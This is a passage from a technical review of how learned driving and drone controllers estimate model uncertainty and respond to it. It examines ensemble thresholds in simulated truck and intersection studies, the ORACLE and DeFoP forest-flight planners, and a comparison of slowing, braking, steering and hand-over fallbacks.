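The two 2020 studies measured disagreement by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the ten values divided by their mean. In the example above, it is 0 in the familiar situation and 0.28 in the strange one. The trained vehicle then chooses its action as follows:

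1. For each available action, it computes the mean and the coefficient of variation of the ten values.
2. It rules out every action whose coefficient exceeds a threshold.
3. Of the remaining actions, it takes the one with the highest mean value.
4. If none remain, it takes the fallback action.

Kahn and colleagues' planner lowers the speed gradually as disagreement grows. In Hoel and colleagues' method, disagreement has no effect until it reaches the threshold, at which point the method forbids the action however good it looks. They suggest that a more advanced safety system could use a continuous measure of confidence instead.

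### A truck on a one-way highway

The simulated highway had three lanes in one direction and carried a 16-metre truck and 25 cars whose preferred speeds ranged from 15 to 35 m/s. The truck received the exact position and speed of every vehicle within 200 metres. Once a second, it chose among ten actions. Nine combined staying in lane or changing lanes with mild braking, steady speed or mild acceleration. The tenth was hard braking at 4 m/s² in the same lane, which was also the fallback.

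After about four million training steps, the coefficient of variation for the chosen action settled at around 0.01 in familiar traffic and varied little, so Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02. Training included no oncoming vehicles, and in various scenes with one, the coefficient was always above 0.2, ten times the threshold.

They then described two other unfamiliar scenes. In the first, an accident has left a vehicle stopped in the truck's lane, 300 metres ahead. The truck is travelling at 25 m/s, and slower cars in the middle lane prevent it from changing lanes. An ordinary single network brakes too late and crashes. While the obstacle is still far away, the ensemble's highest-valued action is to keep the current speed, which would also have led to a crash. But when the stopped vehicle comes within sensor range after four seconds, the coefficient exceeds 0.02 for every action,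 so the truck falls back on hard braking, early enough to avoid a collision.

In the second scene, the truck is behind a slow vehicle and a car approaches from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s, or about 200 km/h. With the ordinary network, the truck moves into that lane, and the fast car cannot brake in time. The ensemble also gives its highest values to changing lanes, so without the threshold it would have made the same mistake. But the coefficient is above 0.025 for changing lanes and about 0.015 for staying in lane and braking gently, so the truck brakes gently, waits for the car to pass and then overtakes. It does not need the fallback, because the threshold rules out the dangerous action and leaves a reasonable one.

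The two scenes show that the ensemble's preferred action can be as bad as a single network's, and that the threshold can correct it. The margin in the second scene was narrow, however. Although the car was 20 m/s faster than any in training, the truck might still have pulled out in front of it with a threshold of 0.03. A car at 45 m/s might produce less disagreement within the ensemble and still be too fast to brake in time. Hoel and colleagues did not report how the coefficient changed with the car's speed, which would show the speed at which the threshold starts to miss dangerous actions.

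All three kinds of scene are also easy to recognise as unusual. The networks receive each car's speed relative to the truck's, divided by 20 m/s. For a truck at 25 m/s, this input is between about −0.5 and 0.5 for the cars in training, but −1.25 for the stopped vehicle, 1.5 for the speeding car and −2.5 for an oncoming car at 25 m/s. A simple check for speeds outside 15 to 35 m/s would have detected all three. The ensemble still has the advantage that it evaluates each action separately, so it can allow gentle braking while forbidding a lane change. But a comparison with such a check would have shown how much of the benefit required ten networks.

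### Crossing an intersection

The intersection study provides collision rates as well as selected scenes. The learning car approached at 10 m/s from 50 to 60 metres away, while one to four other vehicles drove on the crossing road or roads. In training, their preferred speeds ranged from 8 to 12 m/s. A quarter of them stopped at the intersection, and the rest drove through regardless of what the learning car did. The learning car chose four times a second whether to go first, give way or follow one of the other vehicles. Its fallback was to give way, braking at up to 10 m/s², twice the normal limit.

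The agent gained 1 point for crossing the intersection and lost 1 for a collision, with small deductions for jerky driving. In test runs with familiar conditions, the coefficient of variation averaged about 0.04 and stayed below 0.15 in 99% of cases, so Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2.

Without the threshold, the trained ensemble still had occasional collisions in familiar traffic. In one of them, the car failed to brake early enough to avoid another vehicle. The coefficient had risen sharply in the seconds before, while the car was making its mistakes. With the threshold, the car braked in time. Applying the threshold to all the familiar test runs prevented every collision.

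Hoel and colleagues' explanation is that even familiar traffic contains combinations of positions and speeds that hardly ever occur in training, so the learned parts of the networks have not adapted to the priors there. If so, an ensemble can detect some dangers that a check on vehicle speeds would miss because every speed is within its normal range. The result is stronger evidence for the method than the highway scenes, but it rests on 100 test runs. As with Flögel and colleagues' robot, zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. Hoel and colleagues also chose the threshold from the coefficients in these runs, so the runs are not an independent check on it.

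For the unfamiliar tests, Hoel and colleagues gave all the other vehicles the same speed, which they varied between 10 and 20 m/s. At 20 m/s, both the ensemble and an ordinary network overestimated how much time the car had. A vehicle 40 metres from the crossing arrives in 3.3 seconds at 12 m/s, but in 2 seconds at 20 m/s. In the scene they illustrate, the car without the threshold drives out and crashes. With the threshold, every action becomes too uncertain as the car nears the last point where it can stop, and the fallback prevents the collision.

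The threshold prevented most collisions with fast traffic, and the fallback was used in more runs as the traffic got faster. Hoel and colleagues plot both results as curves but do not state the rates. The axis of the collision graph extends to 30%, which suggests that the highest collision rate without the threshold was not far below that.

The threshold removed "most" collisions outside the training distribution according to the study's abstract, but "almost all" according to its discussion. Tram (2024), in *Learning When To Drive in Uncertain Scenarios*, a thesis by one of the study's authors, presents the same curves and concludes only that "some collisions can be avoided". The safest reading is that the threshold helped substantially but left some collisions at speeds the networks had not trained on.

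### When the mean value is near zero

Dividing by the mean causes a problem at the intersection, where values range from roughly −1 for a certain collision to 1 for a certain success. An action equally likely to end in either has a value near 0, which makes the coefficient large. If the networks' values have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean of 0.9, the coefficient is 0.11 and the action is allowed. With the same standard deviation, the coefficient rises to 1, five times the threshold, when the mean is 0.1, and to 10 when the mean is 0.01.

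The coefficient therefore rises when the networks disagree and also when they agree that the outlook is poor. As a collision becomes more likely, the mean value falls from near 1 towards −1, passing through 0. In familiar traffic, this fall may have caused some of the sharp rise before the crash, with no change in how familiar the situation was. The car should still brake in such a case, so the rule may have been useful for an unintended reason. Plotting the mean and the standard deviation separately for the last few seconds would show how much each contributed.

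When the mean is negative, the formula has the opposite problem. A mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 give −0.8, which is below the threshold, so the action passes unless the program takes the absolute value. This matters only when no better action passes, but the fallback exists for those situations.

On the highway, values are usually far above zero and the ratio is more stable, but the 2% threshold is very sensitive. At a mean value of 80, it corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which is less than the reward for two seconds at full speed. A crash would lower the value by about 90 points, so the networks would exceed the threshold if their estimates of collision probability had a standard deviation of only two percentage points. A modest disagreement about delays would also be enough to exceed it.

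### Faster cross traffic in the 2021 study

In 2021, Hoel and colleagues replaced the coefficient of variation with the standard deviation, without giving a reason. This removes the problem when the mean is near zero, but it makes the threshold depend on the size of the rewards. The agent now gained 10 points for reaching the far side and lost 10 for a collision.

Hoel and colleagues simulated a 12-metre truck that had to give way to dense traffic at an intersection. In training, the other cars had preferred speeds of 10 to 15 m/s. To test the truck in unfamiliar traffic, they raised the upper limit in stages to 25 m/s. The truck started close to the intersection at 7 m/s, with a clear view so that hidden cars would not affect the result. They used 1,000 test runs and repeated the training with five random seeds.

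Without a threshold, collisions increased significantly as the traffic got faster. Lower thresholds reduced them to almost zero, but more runs timed out because the truck had not crossed after 100 seconds. Hoel and colleagues again plot curves rather than give exact rates, on axes that extend to 6% for collisions and 100% for timeouts. A version in which each network also estimated the noise in outcomes showed the same trade-off.

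In one scene, a car approached at 23 m/s and the predicted values for driving on had a variance of 57.8, or a standard deviation of 7.6. For comparison, the standard deviation would be 8 if eight networks predicted a value of 10 and two predicted −10. The truck drove on and crashed without a threshold, but waited with a threshold of 4.

At the highest setting, two thirds of the cars preferred speeds above 15 m/s, and a new car entered about every two seconds. By a rough calculation, about five approaching cars were within the truck's 200-metre sensor range at any time, and the chance that all of them preferred 15 m/s or less was below 1%. A truck that refused to cross whenever one of the faster cars was in range would almost never cross, which would explain the timeouts. The truck needs to reject short gaps but accept long ones, and an estimate that responds mainly to unfamiliar speeds may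 not distinguish between them.

The 2021 results also offer some support for the earlier explanation of collisions in familiar traffic. At 15 m/s, the highest speed in training, the threshold still reduced collisions somewhat. This reduction probably reflects real disagreement about rare situations, since the standard deviation doesn't grow just because the mean approaches zero.

The fallback also changed, because a truck that always stopped might come to a halt in the path of other cars. The truck stopped only if it could do so before the intersection, and otherwise took the action the ensemble ranked highest. At 7 m/s, with a braking limit of 3 m/s², it needed about 8 metres to stop, so an alarm raised any closer to the intersection had no effect.

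### Thresholds set from familiar traffic

The two 2020 studies set their thresholds from the coefficients observed in familiar traffic, while the 2021 study compared several thresholds, including in unfamiliar traffic. Tests in familiar traffic can show how often a threshold would interrupt ordinary driving, but not how many unfamiliar dangers would fall below it. Measuring that requires a wide range of unfamiliar situations, and the three studies tested few. The highway study reports selected scenes and no collision rate for unfamiliar traffic. The intersection studies have many more runs, but they made traffic unfamiliar by changing the speed of the other vehicles. None tested a situation with a pedestrian, a cyclist, an unusual road layout or a driver who behaves strangely at a normal speed.

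Needless alarms also received little attention. The highway study didn't use the threshold in its test runs in familiar conditions, so the rate of unnecessary hard braking is unknown. The truck makes a decision every second, so if even one decision in a thousand triggered the fallback, the truck would brake hard about every 17 minutes.

All the driving was simulated, and the vehicle knew the exact position and speed of each visible car. Real sensors make errors, and Hoel and colleagues left the effect of those errors for later work. In Lütjens and colleagues' work, sensor noise raised the uncertainty estimate considerably, so a threshold set with perfect measurements might trigger too often on a real road. In *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning*, Hoel (2021) assumes that a separate safety system always monitors the decisions, and states that the uncertainty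 methods "cannot independently guarantee safety".

Vehicles that the sensors can't see are another difficulty. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) describes an ensemble of networks that predict what a car will observe next, and estimates model uncertainty from how much their predictions disagree. If the visible traffic is easy to predict, the networks may agree even when another vehicle is hidden.

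### Driving studies from 2025 and 2026

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) tested uncertainty estimates on far more traffic, sorting 113,000 simulated drives into ten equal groups by their Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty. A drive failed if the vehicle collided, left the road or did not finish. The failure rate rose steadily from 1.01% in the least uncertain group to 14.96% in the most uncertain. After a simple adjustment, the uncertainty also gave failure probabilities on 10,000 new maps with an average error of 1.4 percentage points.

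An alarm for the most uncertain tenth of drives would still be needless in about 85% of cases. It would also miss many failures. If the failure rate grew by the same factor from each tenth to the next, the top tenth would contain only about 27% of all failures. The study ranks whole drives, so it doesn't show whether the uncertainty rose early enough to brake. It uses the estimate mainly in training, where vehicles earn a reward for creating situations that raise their neighbours' uncertainty. Hoel and colleagues had similarly suggested that directing training towards uncertain situations might matter more than triggering a fallback.

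*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examines the 100 most uncertain moments in a full run of a simulated driving benchmark. Other road users were involved in 83 of them, and the other 17 had no visible cause. Of the 100 moments, seven included a collision and another nine included some other unsafe behaviour, so an alarm at every one would have gone off 84 times when nothing went wrong. The car often slowed down at these moments without a rule requiring it to, which may have prevented some collisions. The analysis does not count the collisions that happened at less uncertain moments.

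*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) also uses an ensemble of networks. Each network estimates the average of an action's worst outcomes, much as in Stachowicz and Levine's off-road car, and the disagreement between these estimates measures model uncertainty. The driving policy learns to choose actions with the best average estimate across the ensemble.

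The most direct recent test of a fallback is in *Centaur* (2025), although it estimates uncertainty from a planner's scores for possible paths rather than from an ensemble. Switching to a cautious path when uncertainty was high notably lowered the overall driving score with every estimate tested. The score also rewards progress, so a lower score does not necessarily mean more collisions. The estimate that best identified failures triggered the fallback most often, so it led to a lower score than a less accurate one. When *Centaur* instead used the estimates to adjust the planner's network during the drive, that same estimate gave the best score.

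## Small drones flying among unseen obstacles

The simulated vehicles in the Gothenburg studies had exact measurements of their own speed, but a small drone indoors or under trees has to estimate its speed from cameras and motion sensors. An error in that estimate can cause a collision even if the drone has detected every obstacle. *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction* (Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner, ORACLE, that accounts for both this error and model uncertainty. In simulated flights among new obstacles with a large error in the speed estimate, ORACLE reduced collisions from 20 to 10 in 20 flights. Researchers in Finland later tested planners derived from ORACLE on drones in dense forest, where completed flights rose from 5 in 15 to 15 in 15 after a series of changes, mostly to the drone's perception and control.

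### Learning from random flights in simulation

Nguyen and colleagues trained ORACLE's collision predictor once, outside a reinforcement-learning loop, on about 1.5 million examples from simulated flights. In each flight, the drone carried out random commands until it hit something or ran out of time. Kahn and colleagues' drone instead alternated between flying and retraining. Both methods use the collision predictor inside model-predictive control. Because all of ORACLE's training crashes are simulated, its uncertainty estimate doesn't have to make training gentler and matters only once the drone is in use.

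The network receives a depth image, in which each pixel gives a distance, along with the drone's estimated forward speed and turning rate. For each of 64 motion primitives, it predicts the probability of a collision at each of the next 18 time steps. Each primitive has a fixed speed and steering angle, with the angle inside the camera's field of view.

Two training choices made the network cautious regardless of uncertainty. The penalty for a missed collision was larger than for a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues also added obstacles to the simulator with holes that were barely large enough for the drone or too small, because real depth cameras often leave gaps at reflective surfaces, and these gaps look like openings. On simulated examples held back from training, the network detected 97.4% of collisions, and 98.3% of its collision predictions were correct. Those examples came from the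 same kinds of surroundings as the training data, so the figures don't measure how well the network would do among new obstacles.

### Two kinds of doubt in one score

ORACLE calculates a score for each primitive and then chooses among them:

1. It adds up the 18 collision probabilities, giving earlier steps more weight. Step i has the weight e^(−λ(i−1)), where λ is a positive constant, unrelated to the λ in Kahn and colleagues' method.
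2. It repeats the calculation for five versions of the drone's motion: the current estimate, a higher and a lower speed, and a higher and a lower turning rate. The expected size of the estimation error determines how far these sample points lie from the current estimate. This technique is known as the unscented transform.
3. It does all of this under five dropout masks. Each mask n gives a mean cost μₙ and a variance σₙ² over the five sample points.
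4. It averages the five means to get μ̄ and calculates the total variance, V = average of [σₙ² + (μₙ − μ̄)²].
5. The primitive's score is μ̄ + α√V, where a larger α makes the drone more cautious.
6. The planner discards every primitive whose score exceeds the lowest score by more than a fixed margin. From the rest, it picks the one closest to the goal direction.

The cost in step 1 can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. With λ = 0.1, the cost is 8.8 for a collision that is certain at the first step, because every later step also counts as a collision, and 2.5 for one that is certain at the tenth step.

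The total variance adds the effect of the motion error under each mask to the disagreement between masks. In this invented example, two paths have the same score, but motion error and mask disagreement contribute differently to each.

| | Left path | Right path |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost under the five masks | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Variance from motion error | 0.04 | 0.02 |
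| Variance between masks | 0 | 0.02 |
| Total variance | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Score with α = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the left path, the predictions match across masks, and all of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the drone's exact motion. On the right path, half of it comes from the masks giving different predictions from the image. The planner can avoid a path without knowing the source of the uncertainty, but an engineer would need to know it, because a better speed sensor would help on the left and more varied training data would help on the right.

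The larger source of uncertainty also tends to dominate the total, because the sources' variances add, rather than their standard deviations. If motion error alone gives a standard deviation of 0.3 and the masks alone give 0.1, the total standard deviation is only 0.32.

Each planning cycle requires 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600 predictions. To save time, Nguyen and colleagues apply dropout only in the part of the network that processes the image, so this part runs only five times. The cycle takes about 47 milliseconds on the drone's computer, including 6 for the image part and 20 for a filter that repairs the depth image.

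In the last step, the planner compares each score with the lowest one, so uncertainty that raises all 64 scores equally has no effect. If the predictions for every direction varied across the masks by the same amount, the drone would fly on as it would in a familiar place. The final choice also depends only on direction, so uncertainty mostly affects steering, and the planner has no fallback action when every primitive looks dangerous.

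### New obstacles and a wrong speed estimate

Nguyen and colleagues compared ORACLE with a planner that used the same network without dropout or the sample points for motion error. Each planner made 20 simulated flights in each of two environments, at a reference speed of 1.25 m/s with a 100-second limit. One environment contained familiar kinds of obstacles, and the drone's motion estimates were exact. The other contained new obstacles, and the drone underestimated its speed by 1 m/s and overestimated its turning rate by about 6 degrees per second.

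| Environment | Planner | Flights with a collision | Mean flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar obstacles, exact motion | Plain | 0 of 20 | 100 s |
| Familiar obstacles, exact motion | ORACLE | 0 of 20 | 100 s |
| New obstacles, wrong motion estimate | Plain | 20 of 20 | 25.9 s |
| New obstacles, wrong motion estimate | ORACLE | 10 of 20 | 62.9 s |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 20 collisions and 10. If ORACLE's ten successful flights each lasted the full 100 seconds, its ten failed flights must have averaged about 26 seconds, the same as the plain planner's. So ORACLE prevented collisions in half of its flights but didn't generally delay them in the other half.

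The comparison can't show how much dropout contributed, because ORACLE differs from the plain planner in both dropout and motion sampling, and the second environment differs from the first in both its obstacles and its motion estimates. All of the benefit could have come from motion sampling, since an error of 1 m/s is 80% of the drone's reference speed of 1.25 m/s. Flights among new obstacles with exact motion estimates would have tested dropout by itself, and flights among familiar obstacles with wrong estimates would have tested motion sampling. Running each component without the other in the second environment would also have separated their effects.

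Some of the benefit may not have come from the uncertainty term. ORACLE averages 25 predictions per primitive, which can improve the estimate of the mean cost even with α = 0. The added term also spreads the scores apart, so fewer primitives fall within the fixed margin and the drone gives up more progress towards the goal for safety. A plain planner with a narrower margin might have avoided some of the same collisions. Kahn and colleagues' control added the same constant to every movement, which wouldn't work here because a constant cancels out when the planner compares scores.

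The sample points represent an error that could go in either direction, and the engineer or the motion estimator supplies its size. In the simulation, the error always went the same way. Sampling helps against such an error only if one of the points lies near the true speed. A later version of the system used a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, and with that value an error of 1 m/s would put the true speed five standard deviations from the estimate.

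### A corridor and a mine

Nguyen and colleagues then used the network, trained entirely in simulation, to fly a real drone that was 43 centimetres across, weighed 1.2 kilograms and had a frame that could survive collisions. In a building, the drone followed directions from a separate route planner through corridors full of obstacles that it had not encountered in training. In an underground mine near Trondheim, it flew 110 metres through a narrow passage, although darkness made its motion estimates unreliable and the depth images were imperfect.

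At one point in the mine, a fence stood to the drone's right. Nguyen and colleagues say the drone avoided steering into it because the training obstacles had included some with narrow holes. If so, the drone did not depend on recognising the fence as unfamiliar, because the designers had anticipated the danger. The two flights are good evidence that a predictor trained on simulated crashes can work in real places, but they provide little evidence about the uncertainty estimate, because the plain planner did not fly the same routes.

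### Successors that changed the perception

The same laboratory next worked on obstacles that depth cameras barely detect, such as rods and wires. *Semantically-enhanced Deep Collision Prediction for Autonomous Navigation using Aerial Robots* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and Alexis, 2023) replaces the part of ORACLE that processes images with the encoder of a variational autoencoder, the kind of network McAllister and colleagues used to redraw images. The encoder compresses 129,600 depth values into 128 numbers.

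To keep the autoencoder from losing thin objects, Kulkarni and colleagues labelled them in some of the training images and increased the penalty for reconstructing them badly. Each pixel of an object covering p pixels counts 6,000/p times as much as an ordinary pixel, with a minimum of 15 times. For example, each pixel of a rod covering 100 pixels has a weight of 60, so the whole rod counts as much as 6,000 ordinary pixels. Objects of 40 pixels or fewer get no extra weight because they might be sensor noise.

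On real images, this reduced the squared error on thin objects from 69 to 28, while the error over the whole image rose from 350 to 420. This trade-off is reasonable for a drone, which can avoid a wall without knowing its exact shape.

The new system kept the sample points for motion error, which now covered velocity in three dimensions. For the comparison with ORACLE, Kulkarni and colleagues switched off ORACLE's ensemble of networks. Each system made 20 simulated flights of 150 metres at each of three obstacle densities.

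| Obstacle density | ORACLE without its ensemble | New encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 95% | 95% |
| Medium | 75% | 80% |
| Dense | 45% | 60% |

These success rates amount to 43 completed flights out of 60 for ORACLE and 47 for the new system, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a more revealing test, Kulkarni and colleagues ran both predictors on depth images recorded during real flights, without the filter that ORACLE normally uses to fill gaps. ORACLE marked some paths as free that could have led to a collision, and the new system did not.

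This would have been a good test of model uncertainty, because the network had trained only on simulated images and its predictions were wrong on real ones, which looked different. Switching off the ensemble made the comparison of the encoders cleaner, but it also meant the experiment couldn't show whether the uncertainty term would have helped. The term might have ruled out those paths if the networks in the ensemble had disagreed about them, but not if they had all predicted that the paths were free.

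The laboratory also built a planner without a collision predictor. In *Reinforcement Learning for Collision-free Flight Exploiting Deep Collision Encoding*, Kulkarni and Alexis (2024) trained a policy that turns a compressed depth image directly into flight commands. They describe no ensemble or dropout estimate. Instead, they prepared the policy for errors by adding random pushes on the drone, small camera shifts, noisy measurements and delayed images during training. In 500 simulated runs at each level of clutter, the crash rate rose from 0% with no obstacles to 9.9% with 15 and 21.8% with 30. The real drone also flew through two cluttered corridors, speeding up and slowing down as needed. Training with varied errors can thus produce adaptive behaviour without an uncertainty estimate, but the policy does not signal when it meets a situation that its training did not prepare it for.

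### Ensembles or dropout

ORACLE's later versions replaced dropout with ensembles. *Autonomous Drone Navigation in Forest Environments Using Deep Learning* (Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 version as combining deep ensembles with uncertainty modelling. There was some reason for the change, since Kahn and colleagues had warned that dropout underestimates uncertainty, and an ensemble missed fewer crashes than dropout did on McAllister and colleagues' model car.

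Flögel and colleagues found the opposite in tests among pedestrians. Their ensemble's estimate of model uncertainty was always high, and the ensemble could not separate model uncertainty from noise. They also compared the last step before a collision with the moment of closest approach in runs without one. When they added noise to actions or velocities, the dropout estimate from the layers that process observations was higher before collisions, but the ensemble's estimate showed no such difference.

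The robots, networks and ensemble sizes all differed between these experiments, so the results don't show a general advantage for either method that would carry over to drones. A drone must also run its predictions on a small computer. ORACLE applies dropout only to the image part of its network, so five samples take little computation, whereas each additional network in an ensemble needs its own training and memory.

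### From simulated to real forests

Del Col and colleagues, at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute, tested ORACLE in forests, a much harder environment than a corridor. They first flew it in 12 simulated forests with finely branched trees, towards a goal about 30 metres away. The baseline version of ORACLE failed in every forest. A version with Kulkarni and colleagues' encoder, further trained on forest-like scenes, completed 167 of 180 flights. Seven of the 13 failures occurred in the densest forests at 2 m/s, the highest speed. The baseline's failure suggests that allowing for uncertainty helps little if the network's view of the scene omits most of the obstacles.

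The predictor was now an ensemble of three networks, and the planner averaged their collision probabilities. Del Col and colleagues also added an emergency stop, which the original selection rule lacked, for when every candidate movement looked too risky.

In a small patch of mixed forest, the real drone completed all five flights. In a dense spruce forest, it completed flights of 15 and 30 metres, but on two longer flights it lost control after about 45 metres and hit tree trunks. Del Col and colleagues blame the crashes on drift in the motion estimate and the short time to react when the drone passed from open space into dense trees. One of the crashes followed a sudden acceleration in an open area.

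The sample points were meant to protect against errors in the motion estimate. They can do this when the estimate is roughly correct, but the tracking camera sometimes lost track of the drone's motion completely in poor light or fast turns, and then all of the sample points may be wrong. Sampling also affects only the choice of movement and doesn't give the flight controller a better speed estimate for carrying it out.

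### Fifteen flights out of fifteen

A revised system, DeFoP (Deep Forest Pilot), did much better. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* reports 15 flights of 60 metres for each condition in the table. The difficult forest was a dark spruce stand with about 2,220 trees per hectare. The hardest stand had slightly fewer trees, but more branches that were thin and irregular. The last column gives the total straight-line distance covered divided by the number of failures.

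| System and target speed | Forest | Flights completed | Distance per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE with the 2023 encoder, 1.0 m/s | Difficult | 5 of 15 | 63 m |
| The same, further trained for forests, 1.0 m/s | Difficult | 8 of 15 | 95 m |
| DeFoP, 1.0 m/s | Difficult | 15 of 15 | No failure in 886 m |
| DeFoP, 1.3 m/s | Difficult | 15 of 15 | No failure in 883 m |
| DeFoP, 1.0 m/s | Medium | 15 of 15 | No failure in 878 m |
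| DeFoP, 1.0 m/s | Hardest | 12 of 15 | 262 m |

The improvement is far too large to be due to chance, although 15 successes in 15 flights are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18%. Slower flying doesn't explain the improvement. With a target of 1.0 m/s, DeFoP averaged 0.90 m/s and the original system 1.01 m/s, but with the higher target it averaged 1.10 m/s and still completed every flight.

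To make its predictions more stable, DeFoP averages the outputs of three networks trained from different random starts, as the October version did. The paper doesn't describe any use of the spread between those outputs. The planner therefore treats two paths with the same average as equally risky, even if the networks disagree more about one of them, as with the familiar and strange corridors in the earlier example. DeFoP does still use sample points to account for motion error.

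The system relies on a separate geometric check for caution. The designers added it because the network occasionally output unsafe commands, especially in unfamiliar or very cluttered places, where a working estimate of model uncertainty should have ruled out such commands.

The check works on the depth image without a learned network. It divides the image into a grid of directions and blocks a direction if more than a set share of its pixels are closer than a minimum distance. It also blocks neighbouring directions to leave room for the body of the drone. For a drone of radius r, including a safety margin, and an obstacle at distance d, the blocked zone extends by arctan(r/d) to each side. With r = 0.3 metres, this is 17° for an obstacle 1 metre away and 9° for one 2 metres away. The planner may use only commands that point in unblocked directions.

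Unlike an ensemble, the check doesn't become less reliable because a scene differs from the training data. The paper calls the check a formal guarantee of safety, but the guarantee can be no better than the depth image. If the camera doesn't register a branch, both the network and the check treat the space as open. Even a visible twig may cover too few pixels in its part of the grid to block that direction.

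### Other changes and the remaining failures

The geometric check was one of several changes that DeFoP introduced together:

- The drone could move sideways while turning, which allowed sharper curves.
- If the planner kept switching between left and right, a new rule made it favour its current direction.
- A different method of estimating motion, using the drone's stereo camera, replaced the tracking camera that had drifted under the trees.
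- A filter filled gaps in the depth image around obstacles less than 2 metres away.
- The network trained with a wider safety margin around obstacles.
- Faster software raised the planning rate from about 4 to 10 times a second. At 1 m/s, the drone now moved 10 centimetres between plans instead of 25.

The study tested only the complete system, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The most useful addition would be flights with the geometric check switched off. A safer option would be to count how often the check blocked the network's top-ranked movement in the existing flights. If it rarely did, the other changes would have contributed the most.

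An earlier system that builds a map with a laser scanner and plans a path through it also completed all 15 of its flights in the difficult forest, at an average of 0.75 m/s. When its target speed was raised to 2 m/s, it completed only 5 of 15. At low speed, an accurate map can therefore be enough without a learned collision predictor.

The causes of failure are recorded in general terms, not for each flight. The original system had trouble perceiving thin branches and dense vegetation in poor light. The version with further training detected more obstacles but often reacted late, with sharp evasive movements. DeFoP failed three times in the hardest stand, after about 17, 20 and 43 metres, when the drone either collided or could not safely continue. The paper attributes DeFoP's failures mainly to depth images that were noisy or missed branches, which sometimes made the planner's predictions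 too optimistic.

DeFoP runs three networks on every flight, so researchers could check its logs to see whether the networks disagreed in the seconds before these failures. If they did, even a simple penalty on the spread of their predictions might have prevented some of the failures. If all three predicted a clear path, the drone would have needed a better sensor.

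## Slowing, steering away, braking and asking for help compared

The robots and vehicles described so far respond to uncertainty by slowing down, steering away, braking or asking a person for help. Any of these responses can cause a collision in the wrong setting. Hard braking, for example, is dangerous when another vehicle is close behind.

The table compares the responses and includes two systems that don't measure disagreement between networks. *DroNet* (Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues, 2018) sets a drone's speed from a single network's collision probability. *DUGM-R* (Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues, 2026) lets a second policy take over when a wheeled robot seems to be heading for a collision.

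| System | Quantity measured | Type of response | Action | Safe only if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Collision probability, raised by the spread of the logits | Graded | Slow down or change path | Nothing is approaching fast, and a slow collision does little harm |
| Loquercio and colleagues | Collision probability from one network | Graded | Slow down, almost to a stop if a collision looks certain | The network recognises the danger, and a stationary drone is safe |
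| Lütjens and colleagues | Mean and variance of collision probabilities | Graded | Steer away | At least one heading is clear and familiar |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Collision cost plus its spread | Cut-off relative to the best movement | Steer away | The best available movement is good enough |
| Hoel and colleagues | Disagreement about an action's value | Threshold | Forbid the action, and brake hard if none is left | There is room to stop, and vehicles behind can stop too |
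| McAllister and colleagues | Predicted time to collision, reduced by its spread | Threshold | Ask a person for help | The person reacts in time |
| Feng and colleagues | Risk score from one network | Two thresholds | Hand over to a recovery policy | The score is right, and the recovery policy can escape |

With a graded response, a small error in the estimate causes only a small error in speed or direction. A threshold leaves normal driving alone and allows a strong reaction when one is needed, but it treats a borderline action like a reckless one. Hoel and colleagues suggest a scale that would preserve the difference:

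confidence = 1 − (c − c_min)/(c_safe − c_min)

Here c is the coefficient of variation for an action, c_safe is the threshold, and c_min is a lower limit that the engineer chooses. Any score below 0 counts as unsafe. With c_min = 0.01 and their highway threshold of 0.02, gentle braking (0.015) scores 0.5 in the scene with the speeding car, and changing lanes (0.025) scores −0.5.

### Speed with and without the uncertainty term

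DroNet's network takes one greyscale image and outputs a steering angle and a collision probability p. It learned steering from a car's camera. For collisions, Loquercio and colleagues rode a bicycle towards obstacles in a city and labelled about 32,000 images by hand, with 0 for those far from the obstacle and 1 for those very close to it. The drone's commanded speed at step k is

v_k = 0.3 v_{k−1} + 0.7(1 − p)V,

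where V is the maximum speed. The first term smooths the command, but only briefly. After three images, or about 0.15 seconds, the command has made 97% of any change. If p stays constant, the speed settles at (1 − p)V.

A drone with V = 1.6 m/s that follows this rule would fly at 1.52 m/s in both the familiar and strange corridors of the first worked example, because both have a mean logit of −3 and therefore a collision probability of 4.7%. Replacing p with Kahn and colleagues' risk-averse estimate, with λ = 1, barely changes the speed in the familiar corridor (1.51 m/s) but reduces it to 0.88 m/s in the strange one. With λ = 2, the speed is 1.50 m/s in the familiar corridor and 0.11 m/s in the strange one.

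DroNet has only one network, so it can't average predictions across several. In the strange corridor, three of the five invented networks would command at least 1.57 m/s, another 1.00 m/s and the last 0.43 m/s. The drone's speed would depend on which of these networks training happened to produce.

Loquercio and colleagues note that p is not strictly a probability and call it an index of the network's uncertainty, but it does not measure model uncertainty. Their drone flew well in several places unlike its training data, including a parking garage, but failed in a forest with no visible path. They suggest adding an uncertainty measure like Richter and Roy's so the drone could switch to a safety mode.

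*A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019) later applied Monte Carlo dropout to the same network design, with 20 passes per image. The estimated uncertainty was low for well-lit images of straight driving and high for images with strong contrasts of light. But the experiment estimated uncertainty about the steering angle on recorded car drives, so it doesn't show whether slowing down when uncertainty was high would have prevented collisions.

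### When slowing down is dangerous

Kahn and colleagues use a collision penalty that grows with the square of the robot's speed. Lütjens and colleagues left speed out of their uncertainty penalty because slowing or stopping is not always safe, for example on a highway or near an agent that is trying to cause a collision.

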